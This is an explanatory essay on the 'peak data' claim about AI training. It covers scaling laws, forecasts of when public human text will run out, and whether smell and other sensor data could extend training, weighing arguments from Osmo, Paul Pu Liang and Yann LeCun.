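# Peak data and unused senses: whether smell and other new kinds of data could extend AI training

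## What the peak data claim says, and what would answer it

Peak data is the claim that the supply of human-made internet data for training AI models has stopped growing in any way that matters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, made it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. His 2014 paper with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had won one of the conference's Test of Time awards, which Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* are given to papers from ten years earlier that went on to shape the field. The paper's approach was to train a large neural network on a large dataset. Sutskever looked back at this approach in his talk, then said that the supply of data had peaked.

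He argued that computing power keeps growing, through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel, something that formed once and that the industry is now using up. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said, according to a transcript on the Chinese developer site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"). He concluded that pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) "as we know it will unquestionably end". He did not predict an end to progress, and he thought the existing data would still let the field "go quite far".

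Sutskever listed three possible next steps that other people were already trying: agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps on their own; synthetic data, which models generate; and more computing at the time of use, so that a model works longer on an answer before giving it. Nobody proposed training on smell, touch or any other sense, either in the talk or in the questions afterwards. One questioner came close to inviting such a proposal by asking which other biological structures in human cognition were worth exploring. Sutskever replied that the biological inspiration behind AI had so far been very modest ("let's use neurons") and that anyone with a specific insight should pursue it. He neither proposed nor rejected the idea that smell could extend AI training. That idea challenges his unexamined premise that the internet is all the data there is.

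The fossil-fuel comparison is loose because training on a text doesn't use it up the way burning uses up oil. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* raises this objection and suggests that the limit is on the knowledge a model can extract. "Not growing" is loose too. The week of the talk, Nicola Jones reported in *Nature* (2024) an estimate by Pablo Villalobos, of the research group Epoch AI, that usable internet content grows by less than 10% a year, while training datasets were more than doubling annually. Read charitably, the claim is about the gap between those two rates.

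Sutskever has not withdrawn the peak data claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he called the data "very clearly finite", but said Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

### Why larger models have needed more data

In pretraining, a model reads a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. Developers could use so much text because it already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it.

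The pieces that the model predicts are called tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", where a common method keeps the ordinary words whole and splits the rarer name into "Lei" and "den". An English token averages about 0.8 of a word. Developers can also cut an image into patches and count each patch as a token, and a similar method works in principle for any modality, meaning a kind of data such as text, images, sound or smell readings. Adding token counts across modalities can mislead, because a model may learn far less from a token of one modality than from a token of another. A good part of the dispute over new senses is about how much less.

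Loss is the error a model makes when it predicts data, and lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the results:

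L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the last term is the loss added because the data is finite.

Sutskever's worry is about what happens when D stops growing. A developer can still push the middle term towards zero by adding parameters, but the last term stays fixed, so the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β however much computing the developer buys.

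Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of a growing computing budget is to increase a model's parameters and its training tokens at about the same rate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a hundred times the computing calls for a model about ten times larger and about ten times the data. They projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion would need 216.2 trillion. An earlier analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that data needs grow much more slowly, by 1.8 times for each tenfold rise in computing, or a little over three times for a hundredfold rise, and much of the later concern about data follows from the correction to that estimate.

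To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Dividing Chinchilla's tokens by its parameters gives the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. This comparison was the only large-scale test of the rule, and every training run behind the formula ended before one full pass through the data, so the formula doesn't cover training on the same data more than once.

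Models are now usually trained on far more data than the 20-to-1 ratio calls for. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median is about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. One reason is that smaller models cost less to run, and the 20-to-1 ratio makes the best use of a training budget without counting that cost. At 210 tokens per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size would be trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Chinchilla was.

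Higher-quality data can instead lower the best number of tokens per parameter, according to work cited in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt. So a token count only partly measures a data shortage.

### Three different shortages

"Running out of data" can mean at least three things, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes using a breakdown credited to Herbie Bradley. A developer short on quantity needs more data of a kind it already has, such as text like Wikipedia's. A developer short on quality needs better demonstrations of skills the data already shows, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. A developer short on coverage needs data about knowledge or skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

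Sutskever's claim is about the quantity of data. As of September 2026, Forethought thinks that limits on both quantity and quality already somewhat reduce what developers gain from scaling up pretraining, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with a larger internet. The overall pace held up because of other techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score.

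Smell is a gap in coverage. Web pages contain plenty of sentences about smells but hardly any readings from an electronic nose, an array of chemical sensors whose joint response serves as a reading of a smell. Such readings would be a new kind of data for developers, and their most direct benefit would be to give a model an ability it lacks now, such as noticing a gas leak. *There's data in the air*, an essay by the founder of the scent-technology company Osmo, nevertheless pitches scent on quantity. It starts from the scarcity of text and offers scent as "a vast untapped data source", but nearly all the benefits it names, including health, air quality and the safety of homes and cars, are matters of coverage.

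A few million well-chosen readings might be plenty for a leak detector, but they would be a tiny fraction of a training set of tens of trillions of text tokens. Collecting more readings would not solve the problem by itself, because in the formula above, L is the loss on text and D counts tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues expected a similar trade-off between model size and data in other modalities, but a scaling law for smell would have its own constants and would predict the error on smell. A trillion smell tokens could make that error very low without changing the text term.

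Smell data can therefore relieve the shortage Sutskever described only if learning about smell makes the model better at other things. Effective data here means the amount of new text that would improve a model as much as the data in question does. If a trillion tokens of smell readings helped a chatbot only as much as a billion tokens of new text, they would count as a billion tokens of effective data.

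### Four conditions for a new modality

The scaling law and the three shortages suggest what a new modality would have to offer to answer the peak data claim. The criteria below are a judgement rather than an agreed test, and most of them don't matter if the goal is only a better leak detector.

1. A large stock of the data exists in recorded form, or people could record one cheaply.
2. The data has content that existing training data lacks.
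3. It comes in a form that models can learn from.
4. Training on it transfers, which is to say that it improves a general-purpose model at tasks outside the new modality.

"Large" here means large compared with the tens of trillions of tokens that developers were already using in 2024. Even a source that large may not last long. Villalobos told Nature that a tenfold increase in the stock of data would allow only around three years of scaling, which follows if datasets double every year. The data also has to be recorded. The air in any kitchen is full of molecules, for example, but nobody has logged them. Web text was unusually cheap for AI developers to collect because people had already written it for their own reasons.

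A large stock of data can still be poor training material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats other modalities as a possible substitute if text becomes scarce, but identifies quality and relevance as the difficulty, since a single video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Context also matters. Language models work because the words around a word reveal a lot about what it means. A sensor reading stored with no record of where it came from, or of what else was happening at the time, gives a model much less context to use.

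Transfer is the most demanding of the four, and text set the standard for it. Sutskever told Patel that more pretraining made a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly", and that developers did not have to think hard about which data to include. A new modality may not bring such broad improvement. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, adding new modalities to a text model of 8 billion parameters at first lowered its scores on general text evaluations by about two points. The scores recovered in a later stage of training, and the 70-billion-parameter version had a visibly smaller drop. This is only one project, and the loss was temporary, but it shows that transfer needs evidence in each case and can be negative at first.

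There is also a tradeoff between new content and transfer. If smell readings mostly repeat what people have already written about food, smoke and disease, a model can easily connect them with the rest of its knowledge but will learn little from them. Readings that contain things no text has ever described would be new, but it is harder to see why they should help a model write a contract or fix a program. A new sense would help most if its data were unfamiliar on the surface but reflected structure that matters in many other areas.

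There are roughly four views on peak data. The first is that human-written text is nearly used up, with Epoch AI projecting that it will run out around 2028, and that this will constrain AI much as Sutskever expected. The second is that new senses, including smell, would supply the missing data. The third is that text already carries most of what those senses would teach, because people have spent centuries writing down what they perceive. The fourth is that models can keep improving without any new kind of recorded data, by making better use of the data they have. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) takes this view and calls human data "underutilized rather than exhausted".

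## The view that human-written text is nearly used up

The case that human-written text is nearly used up rests mostly on an Epoch AI forecast, published in two versions. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text in existence and concluded that the best text would run out within a few years. A 2024 paper with the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) redid the work and moved the date to 2028. The 2024 version makes the stronger case. It estimated the stock of public human text and projected the size of future training datasets to find the year in which a single training run would use the whole stock.

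### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from how often certain words appear in it. They measured word frequencies in a large sample of clean web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages in the sample and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

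A page carries about 7,000 bytes of text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives a rough figure for the stock:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The authors' own median is a little higher, at 510 trillion tokens, and their range runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

The method has some known weaknesses. Its counts come from Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Its sources may also lean towards English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, while one observatory of online languages estimates that the true share is closer to 20%. Correcting for that would multiply the estimated stock by at most 2.25.

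Much of this text is useless for training, because raw web pages are full of advertising, boilerplate and near-copies. Villalobos and colleagues assume that careful filtering keeps 10 to 40% of it, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the median stock. They then multiply the stock by up to five, because a model can train on the same text several times and keep learning, with falling returns. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI puts this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

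Simple arithmetic reproduces both ends of that range. Keeping 10% of 510 trillion tokens and doubling it for repetition gives about 100 trillion, while keeping 40% and multiplying by five gives about 1,000 trillion. The match is partly luck, because this arithmetic leaves out the uncertainty in the number of pages.

### When one training run would need all of it

The largest disclosed datasets in early 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Databricks trained its model DBRX on 12 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. OpenAI and Google did not disclose figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion from estimates of the computing power used to train them.

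The largest datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would grow to 36 trillion after one year, 86 trillion after two and 207 trillion after three. It would reach 400 trillion after about 3.75 years, in early 2028. The target is 400 trillion because people keep writing. At 7% growth a year, 300 trillion tokens of text become about 390 trillion in four years.

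Computing power offers a check on that date. At six operations per parameter per token, the total computing C equals 6 × N × D, and at Chinchilla's 20-to-1 ratio N is D/20. Substituting one into the other gives the formula that Villalobos and colleagues use:

D = √(20/6 × C)

They expected the largest training runs to reach about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028. For a run of that size, the formula gives a dataset of about 410 trillion tokens for a model with about 20 trillion parameters.

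The agreement is less of a coincidence than it looks. Training computing for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and under Chinchilla's ratio data grows with the square root of computing. A developer that keeps up that growth and follows the ratio will need about 2.2 times as much data each year, so the growth rate rests on more than extrapolation from past datasets. Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to the historical trend and the computing formula, and arrived at a median estimate of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

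That interval is narrow for such uncertain inputs because demand grows exponentially. If demand grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, an error of a factor of 2.4 in the stock moves the date by one year. The whole spread from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens moves it by only a little over three years. If the web held twice as much text as estimated, the date would be less than ten months later. The date is much more sensitive to demand. If datasets stopped growing at 40 trillion tokens, no training run would ever use up the stock.

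Developers can also reach the limit sooner by "overtraining", or training on more data per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio. At five times the ratio, a given amount of computing uses about 2.2 times (√5) as much data, and Epoch AI's date moves earlier, to 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, it moves to 2025. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained at roughly ten times the ratio.

Progress would not stop as soon as all the text had been used. A developer with a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still add parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in computing would with unlimited data. It would require up to a thousandfold increase in computing, though, and progress would continue to slow for three to six years before a final plateau. On this estimate, the data shortage that worries Sutskever would begin to slow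 progress in about 2028 and lead to a plateau in the early 2030s, unless something else changes.

### Why the date moved

In 2022 Epoch AI forecast that high-quality text would run out "before 2026", but in 2024 it summarised the same forecast as exhaustion "by 2024". The table of dates in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) explains both descriptions. Its two projections had medians of early 2024 and mid-2024, which match "by 2024", and 90% intervals that ended during 2025, which match "before 2026". Low-quality text was a separate category, with medians of 2032 and 2040.

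In 2022 Epoch AI treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers, so the supply of curated material capped the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Epoch credits two findings from 2023 with raising that cap. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which made the estimate about five times larger. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models can train on the same data more than once without much loss, which Epoch counted as another factor of two to five. Epoch also raised its estimate of demand. In 2022 it estimated that datasets were growing about 1.7 times a year, doubling every 15.8 months. Its later estimate is 2.4 times a year, and this faster growth would use up the text sooner.

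Training datasets passed 10 trillion tokens in the spring of 2024, with DBRX and Llama 3, close to the old forecast's median date. The mistake was to think that no text beyond those 10 trillion tokens was good enough to use.

The forecast date slipped by about four years within two years, which is a reason to doubt it, and someone may yet find another way to enlarge the stock of usable text. However, the largest correction came from counting the rest of the web, which can only be added once. Repeating text in training has diminishing returns, so it can't keep multiplying the stock either.

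Epoch's researchers were also less worried about running out of data than headlines about their work suggested. In 2022, some of Epoch's staff estimated a chance of about 20% that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040. In 2024, the researchers thought developers would probably overcome the limit by using synthetic data, learning from other modalities and using data more efficiently. The view that a shortage of text will constrain AI much as Sutskever expected depends on both their estimate of the stock and considerable pessimism about these alternatives.

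### Dataset sizes since the forecast

For a year, dataset size grew almost exactly as forecast. Epoch AI's table of training datasets lists Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's dataset a year earlier. Disclosed sizes have not grown since then. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained one model on 32 trillion tokens and a larger one on 33 trillion.

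| Date | Model | Disclosed tokens | Size if growth had stayed at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 100 trillion |

Smaller developers are further below the line. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, or more than 15 trillion if the text is split the way other models split it, so token counts are comparable only to within about a fifth. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, including synthetic data.

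One apparent exception is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which Epoch AI's table lists at 150 trillion tokens. That figure is probably an estimate worked back from computing power, not a number from OpenAI. If it is right, OpenAI was already at three times the trend, though it would still be unclear how much of the data was human text or how many times that text was repeated in training.

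So the trend has not held in public figures since April 2025. The flat line may have more to do with which developers disclose their figures than with an early shortage of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or fifty times as many. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run with as much computing as DeepSeek's would need only about 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek was already using far more text than that, so it had little reason to triple the amount.

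The same formula gives about 41 trillion tokens for a run of Grok 4's size, and about 90 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Both figures should be lower if some of that computing went into reinforcement learning. Only 50 to 200 trillion tokens survive filtering, before any repetition, which suggests that the leading closed laboratories could already be short of fresh, good text. The forecast date stays about the same, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and fivefold yearly growth from its training computation would reach 5 × 10²⁸ operations in the first half of 2028.

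Nobody outside those laboratories can check this. Even developers of open models usually disclose how much data they used but seldom what it was. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 with open weights but limited access to data and code, 23 met the standard for disclosing data size, five met the standard for disclosing how the developer acquired the data, and none met the standard for disclosing what subjects the data covered. Disclosure got worse in 11 of the 24 comparisons between one release and the next and better in six. The amount of human text could therefore have fallen or risen while the total stayed at 33 trillion tokens.

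Epoch AI's later work keeps the estimate of the stock but softens the forecast. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year and that the largest training runs could still use all public human text before 2030. But it expects growth in human-written data to slow, because developers are moving computing into reasoning training, which needs little human-written text. It estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of human-written tokens and generated trillions more. The research from April to November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covers chips, data centres, computing budgets and robots, and does not include a new estimate of the text stock.

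### How developers behave when text is short

OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly acknowledged the problem by December 2024, according to Nature. An OpenAI spokesperson listed synthetic data and partnerships for non-public data among the company's sources. Villalobos told the journal that he didn't think anyone at the large companies was panicking, "or at least they don't e-mail me if they are". Sutskever was still calling the data finite a year later.

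How developers use their data is better evidence than what they say about it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, then for another trillion on the part of the same corpus that passed a much stricter filter. The A.X K2 team built a system to recover text from PDF files and generated synthetic data with stronger open models. These are sensible ways to improve quality, so they do not prove a shortage, but they are also what one would expect if the next trillion tokens of good web text were no longer easy to find.

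Some languages have already reached the limit. *Arkios* (2026), which describes a small English and Nepali model, reports that all the public Nepali text it was practical to collect came to about 4.18 billion tokens. Training ran for 150 billion tokens in total, which meant repeating the Nepali text many times while using only part of the English web text. The paper concludes that the way to improve the model's Nepali is to collect more Nepali text, not to build a larger model or add more English. Nepali is an extreme case, but it shows that a global total can hide shortages in many individual languages.

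### Websites that shut out crawlers

Villalobos and colleagues based the supply side of their 2024 forecast on a count of the pages in Google's index, but AI developers are not allowed to take every page that Google can index. Website owners can use a file of instructions or their terms of use to tell automated crawlers to stay away, and many began to do so after chatbots became popular.

Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a grass-roots group that audits AI datasets, and colleagues studied the highest-quality and most heavily used sources in three common web datasets. The share of tokens from those sources that were off limits to crawlers rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20 and 33% in 2024, Nature reports. Publishers also sued. *The New York Times* filed a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital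 followed in April 2024. OpenAI called the *Times* suit "without merit", and the general defence is that a model may learn from public pages as a person may.

These restrictions hardly affect the forecast, since removing a third of the whole stock would bring exhaustion forward by less than six months. They matter more for quality, because the sites that object tend to have professional writers and editors, and filtering for good text selects those sites. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove copies that developers already hold, so the main loss is new writing. A developer that respects the restrictions ends up with a large web archive whose best text is increasingly out of date. Longpre expects academics to suffer most if courts require payment, since they have the least money for licences.

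### Private text

One objection to the forecast is that most of what people write never appears on the open web, including messages, emails and posts that only their friends can see. If there is much more of this private text than public text, human-written text is not nearly used up, and developers just lack permission to use the private text.

In response to this objection, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text closed platforms hold. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month, and they estimated its accumulated text at around 100 trillion tokens. Their estimates for Twitter and Instagram were 17 trillion and 8 trillion. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, they divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic. Facebook's share is 3.6%, for example, which implies about 3,000 trillion tokens overall. The same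 calculation for Reddit, which is public and which they included as a check, gives only 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four results is 760 trillion, which they consider accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Instant messages come to a similar amount. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The paper uses 4.5 tokens per message, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year and a total of more than a quadrillion (1,000 trillion). The conversion from words to tokens seems to be backwards, though this makes little difference to the argument. At 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words make about 7 tokens, which would give nearly 260 trillion tokens a year.

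Adding closed platforms and messages to a generous estimate of the open web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens, so the objection is probably right that there is more private text than public text. But tripling the stock delays exhaustion by only about a year and a half, for the same reason that errors in counting the web hardly matter. For email, the paper's guess is that a tenth of all messages are unique, at about 50 words each, which comes to some 625 trillion tokens a year. Adding ten years of email would triple the total again, but would delay exhaustion by only a little over one more year at the same growth rate.

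They also doubt that developers could use most of this text. People wrote it without expecting anyone to train a model on it, so using it would gravely violate their privacy and probably bring lawsuits. Social media posts are likely to be worse training material than web pages. The text also belongs to rival companies, so no single training run could draw on all of it.

The point about rival companies is weaker than the other two, because Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A company can often train on what its own users post, and several social media firms told Nature that they do. However, even Meta can't read WhatsApp messages, because they are end-to-end encrypted. A few companies with large platforms still have an advantage. Facebook has perhaps 100 trillion tokens of short, informal text before filtering.

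Developers could also pay people to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those words would come to nearly 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the effective stock that developers already have for almost nothing.

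## The view that new senses would supply the missing data

If people can't write enough new text to matter, developers could record other kinds of data. Sensors don't have to be paid as writers do, and the physical world gives off signals constantly. Supporters argue for this approach in three ways. Osmo, the scent-technology company, makes a commercial case for smell. Paul Pu Liang of the MIT Media Lab has set out a research programme that covers nearly every signal a sensor can pick up. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues from how much data enters a child's eyes.

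### Osmo's case for smell

According to Osmo, chatbots have already been trained on almost all the available text. More image and video data remains, but copyright makes it costly. Computers therefore need "a fresh set of senses", it argues, and scent comes next because the data is "as free and plentiful as the air around us". A language model can write a detective story because it was trained on many of them, and an image model can draw a wizard holding a coffee cup because its training data included many wizards and many cups. Osmo applies the same principle to scent.

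Both examples show a model improving at the kind of thing it trained on. By the same principle, a model trained on millions of smells should be good at smells. But the principle gives no reason to expect better detective stories from that model, and a remedy for the text shortage would have to produce them.

Osmo also argues that the supply of smell data is "almost endless" because every scent is different, just as every photograph is. But variety helps a model only if it follows patterns the model can learn. Every recording of radio static is different too, and a model could train on static forever without learning anything useful. Osmo doesn't estimate how much of the variation in smell follows learnable patterns, how many smell readings exist, or how much they would improve a model at anything else. Its claim that the data is free is also hard to reconcile with its remark that earlier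 methods needed a team working for months to capture one smell, though it says its own map of how molecules relate to odours will make readings easier to get.

Osmo sells smell technology. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but it may explain how quickly the company moves from saying that AI needs more data to saying that AI needs scent. Its follow-up essay, *The Multimodality Revolution*, changes the argument somewhat. It begins with the licensing deals that OpenAI had signed with Reddit, Vox Media, The Atlantic and News Corp. Those deals weaken the point about copyright, since they show that a developer can often pay for restricted data. Osmo then argues that computers "will need all our senses" to understand the world as well as people do. Its examples are a nurse who can smell Parkinson's disease, a sommelier who can tell how much sun a grape got decades ago, and dogs that find fentanyl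 at borders. Osmo expects computers to eventually outdo the best animal noses because they can process more data than any brain.

Those are good reasons to build a machine that can smell, but they are again matters of coverage.

### Liang's research programme

The academic version of this view is broader and more careful. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, sets out a decade of work under the headings of sensing, science and synergy. His stated aim is to improve how people and AI experience the world and each other, so the programme doesn't depend on a shortage of text.

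Sensing means capturing signals that today's models mostly do not receive. Some methods extend sight, such as using wireless signals to reveal what is behind a wall or cameras that can see around corners. Gloves and fingertip sensors record touch. For smell, cheap gas sensors detect volatile organic compounds, the airborne molecules that carry most odours, while larger laboratory instruments separate a sample into its chemical components. Liang calls smell and taste "understudied". He also includes lidar, satellite images, medical tests, wearable devices and the movements of wildlife, so smell is a small part of the plan.

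Under the science heading, Liang distinguishes three ways that different kinds of data can relate to one another. Two signals can be redundant, as when somebody smiles while telling an obviously funny joke. One can carry unique information, as a medical sensor should. They can also be synergistic, meaning that together they reveal something neither reveals alone, as when a cheerful sentence is said in a flat tone of voice and is probably sarcastic.

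Redundant smell data transfers more readily to text than unique smell data, but it adds less new content. Synergy between smell and text might avoid this tradeoff, but it usually requires both signals to be present when somebody uses the model. A kitchen robot could combine a recipe with the smell of burning. A chatbot drafting a contract receives no smell data, so it would benefit only if training on smell had changed how it handles words.

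Combined training also has known failure modes. A model may rely on its dominant modality and ignore the others, which is called modality collapse, or conflicting information from one modality may make it worse at another. A model trained on tens of trillions of text tokens would be especially likely to ignore smell, because ignoring such a tiny share of its data would barely increase its training loss.

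Under synergy, Liang lists six technical challenges:

- integration, or combining signals in one internal representation;
- alignment, or working out which parts of two signals belong together, such as a gesture and a word;
- reasoning across several kinds of data;
- generating several kinds of data at once;
- generalisation, which includes transfer between modalities;
- experience, meaning extended interaction with people and surroundings.

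For peak data, generalisation matters most. A developer can encourage transfer between modalities by training a model to predict one from another, by giving matching items similar internal representations, or by training on all the modalities together. Liang frames the challenge mainly as carrying knowledge from modalities with plenty of data to those with little. That would let a model that has read about ammonia learn to recognise it from fewer sensor readings. This is useful, but somebody who has run short of text and hopes that smell will make up the difference needs transfer in the opposite direction, from smell to text.

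Liang does claim an advantage in quantity. In a passage on reasoning over long recordings, he writes that audio, video and sensor data are "orders of magnitude richer" than the text of the internet, but he gives no figure. He is more cautious about what models would gain from this data. His programme leaves open when transfer appears and whether it needs large models. He also proposes looking for "meta scaling laws", which would predict how a new modality will behave before anyone has collected much data from it. A reliable law of this kind would do much to settle whether smell is worth recording for general training.

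### LeCun's bandwidth argument

LeCun does give figures. In a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, compared a language model with a four-year-old child. He took a typical training set to be 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Reading it all would take a person about 170,000 years at eight hours a day. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and 2 million optic nerve fibres carry about 10 bytes a second each:

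16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in about 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounds to 50. The child passes the model's total after about 300 waking hours, or roughly the first month of life.

LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world, not from language. He wants to build world models, which he described in a talk covered by Brown University (2026) as predicting what the world will be like after a given action. They would learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. He doesn't offer this as a way to keep language models growing. He said on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) that the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models on more synthetic data and refining them further is "just never going to work". Still, if his calculation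 is right, it would undermine Sutskever's premise, because the internet's text would be a small fraction of the data an intelligent system can learn from.

The 2024 lecture also listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. Models trained largely on text have since become very good at mathematics, so that part of the diagnosis is out of date. LeCun's complaint about the physical world has held up better. In July 2026 he was still pointing to the lack of domestic robots, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

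By then he had raised his estimate of the internet's text fivefold and cut his estimate of the child's visual intake by a factor of ten, putting both at about 10¹⁴ bytes.

The smaller figure for the child is easier to defend. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews measurements of the senses, including recordings from guinea-pig retinas which, scaled up to a human eye, suggest about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes at that rate would deliver 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 hours. LeCun's earlier figure works out at 80 million bits a second per eye, close to the ceiling of 100 million that neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculate for an optic nerve under particularly strong stimulation.

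His figure for text seems low, however. The web pages that Villalobos and colleagues counted hold about 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes of text. That is more than even the 2024 figure for what the child sees, and over 17 times the 2026 figure. Both the text and the child's visual data include much that is uninformative.

The supply of video doesn't depend on which ratio is right, since developers can use footage from many people. According to LeCun's slide, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour.

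### Bytes received and things learned

The harder problem with the sum is that it counts bytes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and think, and that tasks such as building something out of wood rely on mental models that have little to do with words. That may be true, but it is an argument about what the data contains and doesn't justify comparing the data by bytes.

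Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, far less than the senses take in. An expert typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, a record holder memorised one of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. By contrast, the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times the rate of behaviour.

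Applying that rate to the child in LeCun's comparison reverses his result. Sixteen thousand hours at 10 bits a second comes to about 72 megabytes, the information in about 115 million words of English. The language model trained on 7.5 trillion words, about 65,000 times as many. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a person who absorbed information at this rate day and night for a century would take in less than 4 gigabytes. By their estimate, children learn a great deal from very little data, so the comparison with children gives little support for collecting more.

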